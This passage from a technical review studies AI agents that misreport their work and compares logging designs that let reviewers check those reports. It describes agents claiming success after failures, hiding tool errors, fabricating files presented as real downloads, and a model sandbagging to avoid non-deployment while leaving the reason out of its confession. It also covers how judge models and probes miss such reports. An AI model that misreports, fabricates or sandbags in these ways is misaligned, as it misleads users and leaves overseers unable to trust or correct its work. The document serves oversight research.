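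A more serious problem is that the measurement combines what the parent and its subagents read, so a claim that contradicts the combined transcripts may contradict nothing in the parent's own context. Whether the parent could have known that its claim was false depends on why its context differs from the combined transcripts.

| How files went unread | What the parent's context contained |
|---|---|
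| The parent neither opened them nor assigned them to a subagent | Its own instructions to the subagents, which left the files out |
| A subagent skipped them and reported this | A message that contradicts a claim of full coverage |
| A subagent skipped them and didn't mention it | No evidence either way |
| A subagent skipped them and claimed to have read them | False evidence of full coverage |

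If an overclaim is defined by the agent's own record, a parent overclaims only in the top two cases. If the subagent said nothing about coverage, "we read every file" is an unjustified guess. If the subagent lied or was mistaken, the parent has repeated a false report, much as Mythos 5 did when it passed on a subagent's wrong explanation of an alert. The published figures combine all four groups, but the researchers saved the subagents' sessions, so it should be possible to sort the 98 explicit false claims in these runs by group.

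The combined count can also hide false reports. If subagents read all 221 files and the parent writes "I read all 221 files", the run counts as complete even if the parent read none of them. In one of the better reports, Claude Fable 5 attributed the line-by-line reading to six parallel reviews and said it had then checked the serious findings against the source.

### Claiming success after a failure

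*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies "false success", a broader problem in which an agent reports that it has finished but a program that checks the final state finds that the task failed. One of the study's two parts uses 9,876 conversations from tau2-bench, a simulation of airline, shop and telephone customer service, with eight model families. In 616 of the 1,730 failures (35.6%), the agent ended by claiming to have completed an action. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

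Advani identified these cases by searching the agent's last message for phrases such as "has been" followed by a completed action. This method can count true statements as false. If an agent cancels a flight as requested but fails to book the replacement, "your flight has been cancelled" is true even though the task failed. A manual check confirmed 91.5% of 200 labels, so the problem may be small.

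The other part uses AppWorld, the set of simulated applications in which Pakhomov and colleagues swapped true tool results for false ones. Agents end a task by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so nobody has to interpret their wording. In 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agent recorded success.

The 75.8% figure comes from runs of four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. Advani excluded 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without recording a status, and also excluded two of the four agent designs because they always recorded "success" when they finished. The figure is therefore the share of the remaining failed runs in which the agent reported success, and it does not measure how often current agents make false reports.

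An agent can also report a false success without overclaiming. If it misunderstands a request and does the wrong thing, its record may not contradict its report. But some of the AppWorld failures do look like overclaims. The pattern that best predicted a false success was a series of calls that only read data, followed by a claim of completion. If the task was to pay a bill, for example, those calls were enough to show that the agent hadn't paid it.

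Agents falsely reported success in 88.2% of their failures on the easiest AppWorld tasks and 70.1% on the hardest. This doesn't fit well with the idea that agents overclaim mainly when work becomes long or tedious. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely reported success had made 23 calls on average, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure, so many of the agents that overclaimed may have stopped before they saw any sign of trouble.

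Advani also examined the written reasoning of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the model with the highest rate on tau2-bench. The model tended to reason that the action should have worked, then move on to telling the customer without checking. This looks more like self-persuasion than a planned lie, but the evidence comes from only one model.

### Why model judges miss it

Many companies would try to catch false reports by having another model read the transcript. Advani tested this with five judge models and several prompts, and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge ranks a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the best result on tau2-bench was 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help.

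The judges seem to have trusted confident wording. They rated runs that ended assertively as more complete than runs that ended with an admission of failure, regardless of what had happened. In AppWorld, where they saw only a list of calls, they appeared to treat longer lists as a sign of success. Their best score there was 0.54, for distinguishing false successes from admitted failures. The list contained no tool results, so a human would have struggled too.

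Simple statistical classifiers did much better than the judges. One based on word patterns scored 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks it had not seen, and one based on sequences of calls scored 0.95 on AppWorld. When each method could flag 10% of tau2-bench runs for human review, the classifier caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%. But the classifiers, unlike the judges, had learned from labelled examples of the same kind of task. A classifier trained on airline conversations and tested on shop conversations, or the reverse, scored below 0.7, and half of the runs it flagged at the 10% level were false alarms.

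OverclaimBench avoids much of this difficulty by giving its judge the list of untouched files. A program establishes what the agent did, so the judge only has to interpret the agent's claims.

### Failures the agents could see

An agent could plausibly overlook an unread file, because it leaves no error message. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) created failures that were harder to miss. They gave 11 models 200 tasks that the agents could not complete as requested, and had GPT-5 judge whether the final answer disclosed the problem.

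| Task | What the agent could see | What it concealed | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from a file with a broken reading tool | Error messages from the tool | That it had not read the file | 62.5% |
| Answer from a file that lacks the answer | The contents of the file | That the file was insufficient | 76.4% |
| Answer from an unreadable file stored beside a similar, readable one | The error, and the contents of the other file | That it had used the other file | 53.6% |
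| Download a report, then do a second task | A set of tools with no way to download | That it had not downloaded the report | 72.1% |
| Download a report that doesn't exist, then do a second task | Web searches that could not find it | That the download had failed | 60.7% |

The evidence is stronger for some tasks than for others. An agent that misreads a vague file and gives a definite answer would count as concealing the file's limits, even if it believed its answer. The broken tool is a better test because the context contained an explicit error. In one log, the agent's own code searched for the dose of a medicine and printed "Dose found: None". The agent then reported a specific dose, although that output was recent and in its context.

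In the two download tasks, agents sometimes wrote the missing report themselves and saved it under the requested name. They did this without indicating that the report was artificial in 22.3% of runs where they had no download tool and 45.0% of runs where the report didn't exist. An oversight is a poor explanation, since the agent had to compose the contents before presenting them as a download. Habit could still explain it, because programmers often create placeholder data to keep a job moving, and a model trained on their work could do the same without intending to deceive anyone. GPT-5 often wrote such files too, but usually labelled them as synthetic.

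The instructions accounted for part of the concealment. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left little room to report a problem. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three models, the share of runs in which the agent hid the failure fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. Telling the agents not to guess and to report anything unusual also greatly reduced concealment, but the same models still hid the failure in 25–50% of runs.

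Guo and colleagues suggest two causes. Training may reward answers that look complete, and harnesses may signal failure too weakly. A tool error usually appears as one more line of text in the context, with no instruction about what to do next, so a model may treat it as a small obstacle. The second cause would make the harness partly responsible even when its record is accurate. They could have tested this by making the same error more prominent, but they didn't.

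### Newer models under pressure

The models in that study are from 2025 or earlier. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, most of them newer, on 477 AppWorld tasks with an added complication, such as a damaged file, a limit on searches, or a message from someone in authority that conflicted with the user's request. A judge compared each report with what the agent had seen before writing it, so a tool result that arrived after a statement couldn't count as evidence that the agent had known better.

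Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misleading reports in 24.8% of the runs that the judge could classify, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 15.0%. GPT-6 Astra did so in 1.7%, and Claude Opus 5 in none of 472. Most of the misleading reports contained a false statement, and the rest mainly left something out. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota without deleting any emails, then reported that it had deleted all the emails the user wanted removed.

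The result for Opus 5 contrasts with OverclaimBench, where the same model falsely claimed a complete review in 36 of its 100 runs. The studies used different judges and tasks, but the kind of evidence may also matter. A failed action leaves an error in the model's context, but nothing there marks a file as unread, so the model has to check for unread files itself. If this explains the difference, Opus 5's false claims of complete reviews are due more to inattention than to a general willingness to deceive.

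In another case, two agents each had to forward an email containing a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One told the user that it was unreadable. The other wrote its own text file, gave it the label's filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. AppWorld's automatic tests gave the second agent the higher score, so training on those scores would reward the fabrication.

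### Signals inside the model

If an agent represents a failure internally while it reports success, its activations might reveal this. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, trained probes on the activations of three small open-weight models as they attempted Guo and colleagues' impossible tasks and similar tasks that worked normally. The probes distinguished runs with false completion claims from other runs with AUROC scores of 0.91 to 0.93. The best judge models, which could read the transcript, scored 0.83 to 0.84. Well before the final message, the probes' risk scores were already higher in the runs with false claims.

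This doesn't show that the models knew they were making false claims. All the false claims came from impossible tasks, while many of the accurate reports came from tasks that worked, so a probe could score well partly by detecting that something had gone wrong. It may even have detected the type of task. Removing the activations from the first step, before any tool had returned a result, lowered the probe's scores for all three models. Xu and colleagues describe the false claims as a mismatch between report and record, and decline to infer that the models intended to deceive.

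The attempt to correct the reports is more informative. When the probe's score passed a threshold, the harness prompted the agent to review its history, check whether its evidence supported its claims, and disclose any failure. This reduced false completion claims from 73.6% to 16.4% for Qwen3-8B under a neutral prompt, and from 57.9% to 19.3% for Gemma3-12B.

The agents received no new facts about the task. They already had the information they needed for an honest report, and most could use it when told to look. This is consistent with their having overlooked the failure, but an agent that had been hiding it might also admit it when challenged. The instruction could also have made agents too ready to admit failure, and counting false completion claims would not detect this.

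Zhang and colleagues also trained probes, but they replayed the transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash. The probe for false statements scored 0.979 on Gemini's runs. This shows that GLM could represent the mismatch when it read the transcript, but it can't show what Gemini represented when it wrote the report.

### Asking for a separate confession

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. A separate reward depends only on the confession's honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats on a task can keep the reward for cheating and earn another by admitting it.

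In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. As described, this is a percentage of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in 40% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 11% of its misbehaviour.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model noted in its reasoning that exact counts were hard to ensure and that it should approximate. It then put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, as if it had counted. In the confession, it admitted that the counts were wrong. The model had evidently doubted the counts when it wrote the answer, so it did not add the labels out of ignorance.

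Most confessions don't include such helpful reasoning. An accurate confession shows that the model could find the fault when asked to look for it, but the model may not have noticed it earlier. Asking a model to check every instruction in turn invites the kind of review that Xu and colleagues' agents did only after the harness prompted them.

According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. This suggests that ignorance is the main limit on self-reports when models are rewarded for honesty. It doesn't show that ignorance causes most false reports in ordinary use, where admitting a failure may reduce the model's reward. OpenAI also found that models confessed to behaviour they had hidden in the main answer, which is evidence against ignorance in those cases.

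*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's confessions before and after a newer round of this training. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was more likely to state plainly that it had failed to follow an instruction, and less likely to say it was unsure. The model may have become more honest, but learning to check its work more thoroughly could have produced the same improvement.

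Results became worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. The model had read that OpenAI would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the missed confessions, it admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the limit, a reason that a log of tool calls wouldn't have shown either.

Confession training changes the same weights that the model uses for its ordinary work, so it could affect that work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting honest reporting in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays off while the main model does the task.

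Barak and colleagues think a model may be better placed than an outside monitor to report on itself, because it can draw on the same internal activations it had while working. They had not yet tested whether a model confesses more accurately about its own transcripts than about another model's.

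## Provenance logging designs compared

Better logging gives an honest agent the facts it needs and gives everyone else a way to check its report. It can't prevent every false report, because agents make false claims even when their records are complete. A log can also serve one of these purposes well and the other badly. Monitoring software may store every detail of a command without showing any of it to the model, while a marker that is enough to warn the model may be too vague for an auditor.

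Provenance is a record of which agent did what, with which inputs, when, and with what outcome. To compare designs, suppose a main agent hands the 500-row copy to a subagent named copier, which starts the script at 14:02:05. At 14:03:20 the user presses Stop and the harness kills the script. The new table holds 312 rows, and the script's last line was "300 rows copied". The sample entries below use each design's own event and field names where it has them, but the layout is simplified and the values are invented.

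### The chat transcript

In a transcript, the model writes the tool call, then the harness adds the result and any interruption marker. The model reads all of it until compaction.

```
tool call     call_7   python copy_rows.py
tool result   call_7   "Cancelled by user"
marker                 turn interrupted, tools may have partially executed
```

This takes little work and puts the warning where the agent will see it. But the entries include no start time or agent name, and the outcome is free text that a program can't reliably interpret.

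A message's role is also a poor record of who acted. Codex lets one agent interrupt another, and until April 2026 it stored the resulting marker as a user message. An agent reading that marker could easily have blamed the user for another agent's interruption. OpenAI (2026) changed the marker to an assistant-authored message, like the other messages between agents.

A crash is harder to record, because the harness may stop before it can write anything. *Fix pending tool result causing Anthropic API contract violation on runtime restart* (alco, 2026) describes an agent runtime that stores each call with a status such as "started" or "executing". If the runtime crashes during the call, that status stays in storage. But when the runtime rebuilds the context, it includes the call without a result, so Anthropic's API rejects the request. The stored status is evidence that the command had been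 running, and a generic synthetic result would hide that evidence from the model.

### An event log from which the harness builds the context

OpenHands keeps the log and the context separate. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an event log that the harness only adds to. Before each request to the model, the harness builds the context from certain kinds of event and leaves out the rest.

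```
ActionEvent       call_7   run copy_rows.py         model reads it
PauseEvent                 user asked to pause      log only
AgentErrorEvent   call_7   "command interrupted"    model reads it
```

The model doesn't see the PauseEvent. If the user later asks why the copy stopped, the agent has to guess unless the error text includes the reason, even though the log records it.

Compaction loses less information in an event log than in a transcript. OpenHands adds the summary to the log as another event, along with a list of the events it replaces, and keeps the originals. An auditor should therefore be able to work out what the model could read at any step and whether the summary had left out a cancellation.

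The log records that the model requested an action, but the paper lists no event for the start of the action. When the harness restarts after a crash, it finds calls without results, and the log looks the same whether a copy never started or stopped at row 312. According to OpenHands, the harness can re-execute such pending actions, and developers had to stop it from creating duplicate results when it misidentified them. Re-executing the copy would be safe only if it had never started.

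Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues measured logging overhead by replaying 39,870 events from 433 programming sessions. Saving an event took a median of 0.20 milliseconds, compared with 1 to 30 seconds for a typical model response. Rebuilding the longest session after a crash took 32 milliseconds. A harness can therefore write an entry before each action as well as after it with little added delay.

In a 15-day comparison in production, failures caused by the system itself fell from 78 per 1,000 conversations in the old version of OpenHands to 30 in the redesigned one. Most of the drop came from removing network connections between components, so it is little evidence of the event log's value. The comparison didn't measure whether agents described their work more accurately.

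### A trace that holds more than the context

Codex can write a more detailed log alongside its transcript. OpenAI's *Rollout Trace* (2026) describes how Codex saves raw events and full payloads to the user's disk during a session. A separate program later sorts them into what the model received and what only the harness handled.

```
TerminalOperation   python copy_rows.py   output "300 rows copied"
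ConversationItem    call_7 result         "Cancelled by user"
```

With both entries, a reviewer can see that the script printed a row count that the model never received. The report "I can't tell how many rows it copied" would then be honest, even though the log contains the count.

The same distinction matters when a user cancels a model's response. Suppose the model has written "The script has reached 300 rows, so I'll" when the user presses Stop. Codex may have received those words without including them in the next request. A trace that stores requests and responses separately can show that the model wrote the words but that later requests didn't include them. If the agent then seems unaware of the 300 rows, that isn't evidence of concealment. OpenAI's description doesn't specify how much of a cancelled response the trace keeps.

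Codex also lets a model write a short program that calls tools. The trace records each call's input and output, while the transcript contains only the program and its final output. OpenAI therefore warns that a payload from the runtime is "evidence, not proof that the model saw the same bytes".

Subagents share their parent's trace, so a reviewer can follow copier's final message to the notice the main agent received. However, tracing is off by default, and Codex keeps running if it can't write to the trace. Continuing makes sense for a debugging tool, since a full disk shouldn't end someone's session. For an audit log of risky actions, the harness needs to hold each action until its record is on disk.

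### Trace spans

Companies often monitor software with spans, which are timed records of single operations, each linked to the operation that started it. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such monitoring, has fields for AI agents.

```
invoke_agent copier      gen_ai.agent.name = copier
  execute_tool shell     gen_ai.tool.call.id = call_7
                         start 14:02:05, end 14:03:20
                         error.type = cancelled
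```

The software that runs the agent writes these entries and sends them to a monitoring system, where the model normally can't read them. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes fields for the agent's name, identifier and version, so spans are good at showing which agent did what if developers fill these fields in. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, advises giving each subagent its own name, because otherwise the span appears under "Unknown". The links between agents can also be wrong. According to Claude Code Digest (2026), Claude Code's background subagents didn't appear properly under the agent that launched them until a fix in version 2.1.145.

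Spans are much worse at recording unfinished work. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the result field as what the tool returned "if execution was successful". The line "300 rows copied" came from a script that didn't finish, so it has no standard place in the record. There is also no standard field for who stopped the call. OpenTelemetry's usual software exports a span only once it ends, so if the harness crashes during the copy, the monitoring system may receive no record of the copy.

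Many monitoring systems save money by keeping only a sample of traces. Sampling works well for measuring average response times but poorly for checking one agent's report, because a missing span might mean only that the system didn't keep it. TrueFoundry, another vendor, says the conventions are still in development, so the field names could change.

### Provenance graphs

A provenance graph can show how a mistake spread from one agent to another. PROV, a general provenance standard from the web standards body W3C, has three basic classes: entities (data), activities (processes) and agents (people or software). *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV with classes for AI agents, their tools and their calls to a model.

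```
copy_run_7   wasAssociatedWith   copier
copy_run_7   used                old_table
copy_run_7   wasInformedBy       model_call_31
new_table    wasGeneratedBy      copy_run_7
```

Developers wrap each tool in a short piece of code that records the tool's inputs and outputs when it runs. A similar wrapper around the model records prompts and responses. The model doesn't read the provenance graph by default, but a separate agent in the system answers questions about it.

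The graph adds little for the row copy alone. It correctly links the new table to the run that wrote to it, but its links and classes don't show whether the copy was full or partial. If the harness kills the tool before it returns, the wrapper may also have no output to record.

The graph is more useful when copier's work feeds into someone else's. In the earlier case, a subagent checked only 100 rows and wrote "The rows match". A reviewer could follow the links from the main agent's final report to the subagent's message, then to the query, and see that the check was partial. Without the graph, the reviewer would have to search two transcripts.

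Souza and colleagues demonstrated the system on a planned process for 3D-printing metal parts at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an agent chooses the settings for each layer. One bad choice can affect every later layer, so it is useful to trace errors back to their source. The live link between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development. They also didn't measure whether the graph helped anyone find mistakes faster.

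### Durable execution

Durable execution systems let a long job continue after the computer running it crashes. In Temporal, one such system, a central service keeps the history and separate worker programs do the work. According to Temporal's *Events and Event History*, the service adds an ActivityTaskScheduled event, with the task's inputs, before any worker picks the task up. If the worker crashes partway through the task, the history still contains the request.

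```
ActivityTaskScheduled   copy_rows, 500 rows
```

This entry would look the same if the worker had never begun, because Temporal writes its ActivityTaskStarted event only when it writes the outcome. According to *When does Temporal write the ActivityTaskStarted event into workflow history?*, Temporal does this to stop repeated attempts from filling up the history. Temporal terminates a job whose history exceeds 51,200 events. Someone who needs to know whether the copy has started can look up its live status, as *ActivityTaskStarted event versus WorkflowTaskStarted event* explains.

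Workers can also save their progress by sending heartbeats, short messages showing that they are still running. In an example from Temporal's *Long-Running Activity*, a worker processes a file and sends its line number every 100 lines, much like the copying script. After a crash at row 312, a new worker would read the saved number, 300, and continue from row 301. It would copy rows 301 to 312 again, leaving 512 rows in the table unless the script skipped rows already there. Temporal warns developers to make such repeats safe.

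```
ActivityTaskScheduled   copy_rows, 500 rows
ActivityTaskStarted
ActivityTaskCompleted   500 rows
```

The finished history has no separate events for the attempt that died. An agent that read it would probably report a clean copy.

Saved progress can also lag behind the work. *Activity HeartBeat Issue* explains that Temporal's Go toolkit groups heartbeats and sends only the latest, for example after 8 seconds of a 10-second limit. The saved number could still be 200 when the script stops at row 312. It is therefore a minimum count of the finished rows, provided the script saves the rows before it reports them.

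A worker receives a cancellation only at its next heartbeat. If the user cancels at row 312 and the script sends a heartbeat every 100 rows, it will copy 88 more rows before receiving the cancellation. The statement "You stopped the copy at row 312" would then be false, because the user cancelled at row 312 but the copy continued to row 400.

Temporal doesn't record heartbeats as events in its history. AWS describes a workflow service that does better in one respect, because when a task times out, the timeout event includes the details from its last heartbeat. "300 rows" would then stay in the log permanently.

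Temporal is also unusually good at recording who ended a job. According to Temporal's event reference, a termination event includes the reason and the identity of the program that requested the termination. In a feature now in pre-release, the service fills in the identity from the caller's login, so the caller's code can't forge it. But if several agents share a login, as copier and the main agent might, the history can't show which of them acted.

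### Intentions and transactions

A harness that writes an entry before and after each action can still crash between the action and the second entry. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) treats this gap as one the harness cannot close alone. Before acting, the harness can record the intended action and an identifier for it. After a crash, a replacement finds the unfinished entry and retries with the same identifier. The receiving service then has to recognise the repeat, or someone has to compare the records to determine what happened.

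Such an identifier is an idempotency key. A service that supports these keys applies a request only once, however many times it arrives. If each row had its own key, a second run of the copy would not duplicate the first 312 rows.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* builds its key from the agent's identifier, the type of action, the content and an approximate time. If a restarted subagent got a new identifier and recalculated the key, the service would treat its retry as a new request. Saving the original key with the intention and reusing it for the retry avoids this.

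*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats a group of tool calls as a transaction, which either takes effect as a whole or not at all. A wrapper around each tool records what the call may change and whether the change can be undone. Atomix runs reversible actions immediately and undoes them if the transaction fails. It holds back irreversible actions, such as sending an email, until it is safe to commit the whole group.

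```
effect    insert rows into new_table   reversible   key copy-7
abort     tool failed
undo      delete the inserted rows
outcome   clean
```

The table would end up empty, so the agent could report "The copy failed, and nothing from it remains". If Atomix couldn't delete the rows, it would record the outcome as "unresolved" and notify the human operator. It has a separate outcome for transactions in which one irreversible action succeeded and a later one failed.

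Holding back actions creates a new way for an agent to make a false report. When an agent sends an email through Atomix, it immediately receives a synthetic result showing that the email is queued. If the agent then writes "I sent the email", the report may be false, because the transaction can still fail and Atomix may never send the email. The agent has to wait for the final outcome before it can accurately report the email as sent.

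Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on simulated shop customer service with GPT-4.1, injecting faults into tool calls with a 30% chance per call. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without leftover or duplicate changes, while most alternatives completed at most two. A simpler method that restores a checkpoint and replays the work completed 16, so Atomix's transactions showed little clear advantage in this test. In another test, Atomix blocked all 500 emails it should have blocked and released all 500 valid ones. The replay method cannot recall an email that has already been sent.

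These benefits to the work are substantial, but they aren't evidence that agents described it better. They also depend on developers classifying each action correctly. The prototype runs in a single process, and its protection against duplicates after a crash has passed only small unit tests.

### Receipts from outside the harness

A receipt is a record made by whatever carried out the action, such as a database, a payment company or the operating system. When data is copied into a database, for example, the database can count its rows even if the agent and the harness are both wrong about the copy.

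```
operating system   copy_rows.py   exit code 143 (termination signal)
database           new_table      312 rows, counted at 14:05:10
```

The exit code rules out a normal finish, but it doesn't show who sent the signal or how many rows the script had copied. The row count gives that number, but it was taken at 14:05, after the kill, so it would include any rows another program had added in between.

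A receipt is strong evidence only if it reaches the reviewer unchanged. If the agent copies the row count into its report, the reviewer is relying on the agent again. To avoid this, the database can sign the receipt, or the reviewer can get it directly from the database. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 71 works on tracing agents and found few that reported protecting traces against tampering. The selection was not exhaustive, but the finding is plausible because most tracing tools are built for developers who trust their own logs.

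The harness can also lose the record that an action finished. A user's report titled *`tool_call:completed` event lost after connection reconnect in `stream-json` mode* says that when the connection dropped after a "started" event in Cursor, a coding tool, the "completed" event never arrived, even after Cursor reconnected. In *Agent hangs silently when extension host restarts during in-flight tool call*, a restart erased Cursor's list of pending calls, so when the replies arrived, Cursor found no matching request and discarded them. A start record with no completion record is therefore weak evidence that an action failed to finish.

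### Side by side

The table covers each design as its documentation describes it. "Reaches the model" means without a developer adding something.

| Design | Records the start before the outcome | Separates partial from unknown | Survives a harness crash | Names the agent | Reaches the model | Resists a mistaken or dishonest reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript with markers | Only the call | Only in free text | Saved entries do | Rarely | Yes | Partly, since the harness writes the results |
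| OpenHands event log | Only the call | Only in free text | Yes | Through separate conversations | Selected events | Partly, for the same reason |
| OpenTelemetry spans | Not until the span ends, usually | No | Finished spans do | Yes, if developers set it | No | Partly, but sampling can drop entries |
| PROV-AGENT graph | Not specified | No | Stored entries do | Yes | No | Partly, if every tool has a wrapper |
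| Temporal history | The request | Only through heartbeats | Yes | The account, with a pre-release feature | No | Yes, for who made a request |
| Atomix transactions | The planned effects | Yes, for failed transactions | Not yet shown | Not required | The final outcome | Only if the wrappers are right |
| Receipts | Usually not | Yes, if the service gives counts | Yes, if the service keeps them | Usually only the account | Only if something requests them | Yes, if the reviewer gets them directly |

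These designs work well together, and no single one does everything. For the row copy, a harness could log the planned copy before starting the script, count the rows after the kill, and report both to the agent in the tool result. This would require two extra entries and one database query, and the agent would no longer have to guess how many rows were copied.

### What logging costs

Storage is the smallest cost. In Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues' test, a typical session took up 380 kilobytes and the largest 3.4 megabytes.

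Privacy is a bigger obstacle, because a complete log may contain passwords, customer records or private code. OpenTelemetry's conventions therefore leave out prompts and outputs by default, and a tool's arguments and results are also optional. A default span would show that copier ran a command at 14:02 but not which tables it used. For production systems, OpenTelemetry suggests storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference in the span, so that a company can restrict who reads it. Recording who stopped an action is also a privacy risk. Temporal's identity feature, for example, can expose a user's email address to anyone who can read the history.

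The number of tokens a log uses depends on how much of it the model reads. If each record takes 100 tokens, adding one to every call in a session of 400 tool calls would use 40,000 tokens. In the *RECEIPT* study, only 0.7% to 6.0% of calls timed out, died or moved to the background. At those rates, adding records only to such calls would use about 300 to 2,400 tokens in the same session.

Extra entries could also distract the model, though the evidence is mixed. In KC and Budathoki's study, full logs helped the next agent more than short notes did, while Salle and colleagues found no consistent benefit from saving the full history. Neither study tested status records like these. A sensible default is to show the model unfinished actions and keep everything else where the model can look it up.

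### A minimal record for an unfinished action

Seven fields are enough to prevent most of the confusion about the killed script. The table shows their values just after the kill and again after someone counts the rows.

| Field | After the kill | After the count |
|---|---|---|
| Call identifier | call_7 | call_7 |
| Agent | copier, started by main | copier, started by main |
| Start time | 14:02:05 | 14:02:05 |
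| End time | 14:03:20 | 14:03:20 |
| Stopped by | User | User |
| Last confirmed effect | 300 rows, from the script's output | 312 rows, from the database at 14:05:10 |
| Status | Unknown | Partial |

Writing "partial" in the middle column would be a guess, because the script might have copied all 500 rows and stopped before printing the last line. The count shows that it copied 312. The harness should add this count as a new entry instead of overwriting the old one. Otherwise, a later reviewer might think the agent had known about the 312 rows all along.

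The harness should write the first three fields before the action starts. If the harness crashes, the end time will be blank, and on restarting it should set the status to "unknown", not to "cancelled" or "failed". The "stopped by" field also needs an "unknown" option, so that the harness doesn't name the user by default when the cause is unclear. After a timeout the end time may have to stay blank, because the harness can record when it stopped waiting but not when the script stopped running.

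The record of the last confirmed effect should include its source. A script's output, a heartbeat and the database can all give different numbers, so the agent needs to know where its number came from before repeating it.

Existing designs include most of these fields. Spans record the times and the agent, Temporal records who ended a job, and AWS's timeout event records the last reported progress. Jarmak includes a separate state for work whose external effects are unknown. But none of this work tested the combined record on agents, so its effect on the accuracy of their reports is unmeasured. The closest evidence is Pakhomov and colleagues' finding that true tool results helped agents finish their tasks and false ones hindered them.

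### Checking a report against the record

With such records, a program can do part of a reviewer's job. It splits the final report into claims and matches each one to a call. This is much easier if the harness requires the agent to cite call identifiers, for example "Copied all 500 rows (call_7)". The program then compares each claim with the call's status. If call_7 completed and its result shows 500 rows, the record supports the claim. If the status is "partial", the record contradicts it. If the status is "unknown", the program can send the report back and ask the agent to count the rows.

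The program should also look for unfinished actions that the report doesn't mention. The report contains no claims about them to check, so the program has to start from the list of unfinished actions.

Jarmak recommends a stricter rule for completed work, under which an agent's report can mark an attempt as ready for checking, but only independent evidence can mark the job as done. This removes the incentive to claim success, because claiming it no longer closes the task.

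These checks miss several kinds of false report. A log can confirm that an action happened without showing that it worked. Jarmak describes an analysis of 1,750 coding runs in which one model submitted an answer every time, but an outside test found that it had solved only 44% of the tasks. Its logs would have supported the claim "I submitted a fix" in every run, but checking "I fixed the bug" would have required evidence from outside the logs.

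The evidence may also concern the wrong version of the work, as when Mythos 5 cited a run that came before its latest code changes. A program can catch this by comparing the time of the run with the times of the code changes, but it needs a list of the files the run covers.

Material an agent read may have influenced a claim without supporting it, a distinction Wang, Zhang and colleagues draw in their survey. For example, a wrong summary might lead the agent to say that the copy succeeded. A provenance graph would correctly link the claim to the summary, but that link would only show where the claim came from and give no reason to believe it. They found that none of the benchmarks they catalogued tests the whole chain from the original evidence to the final answer.

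Missing entries cause the opposite error. If the harness failed to log a call, a program may flag a true report as an invention. This could happen when a monitoring system didn't keep some spans, or when a script makes changes the harness doesn't detect. Anyone who finds an entry missing should therefore check the database or the files before accusing the agent of making something up.

A report that contradicts the log can still be honest, for example if the main agent is repeating copier's false claim of success. To tell whether it is, a reviewer needs the exact context the main agent had, which most of these designs don't save as a separate record.
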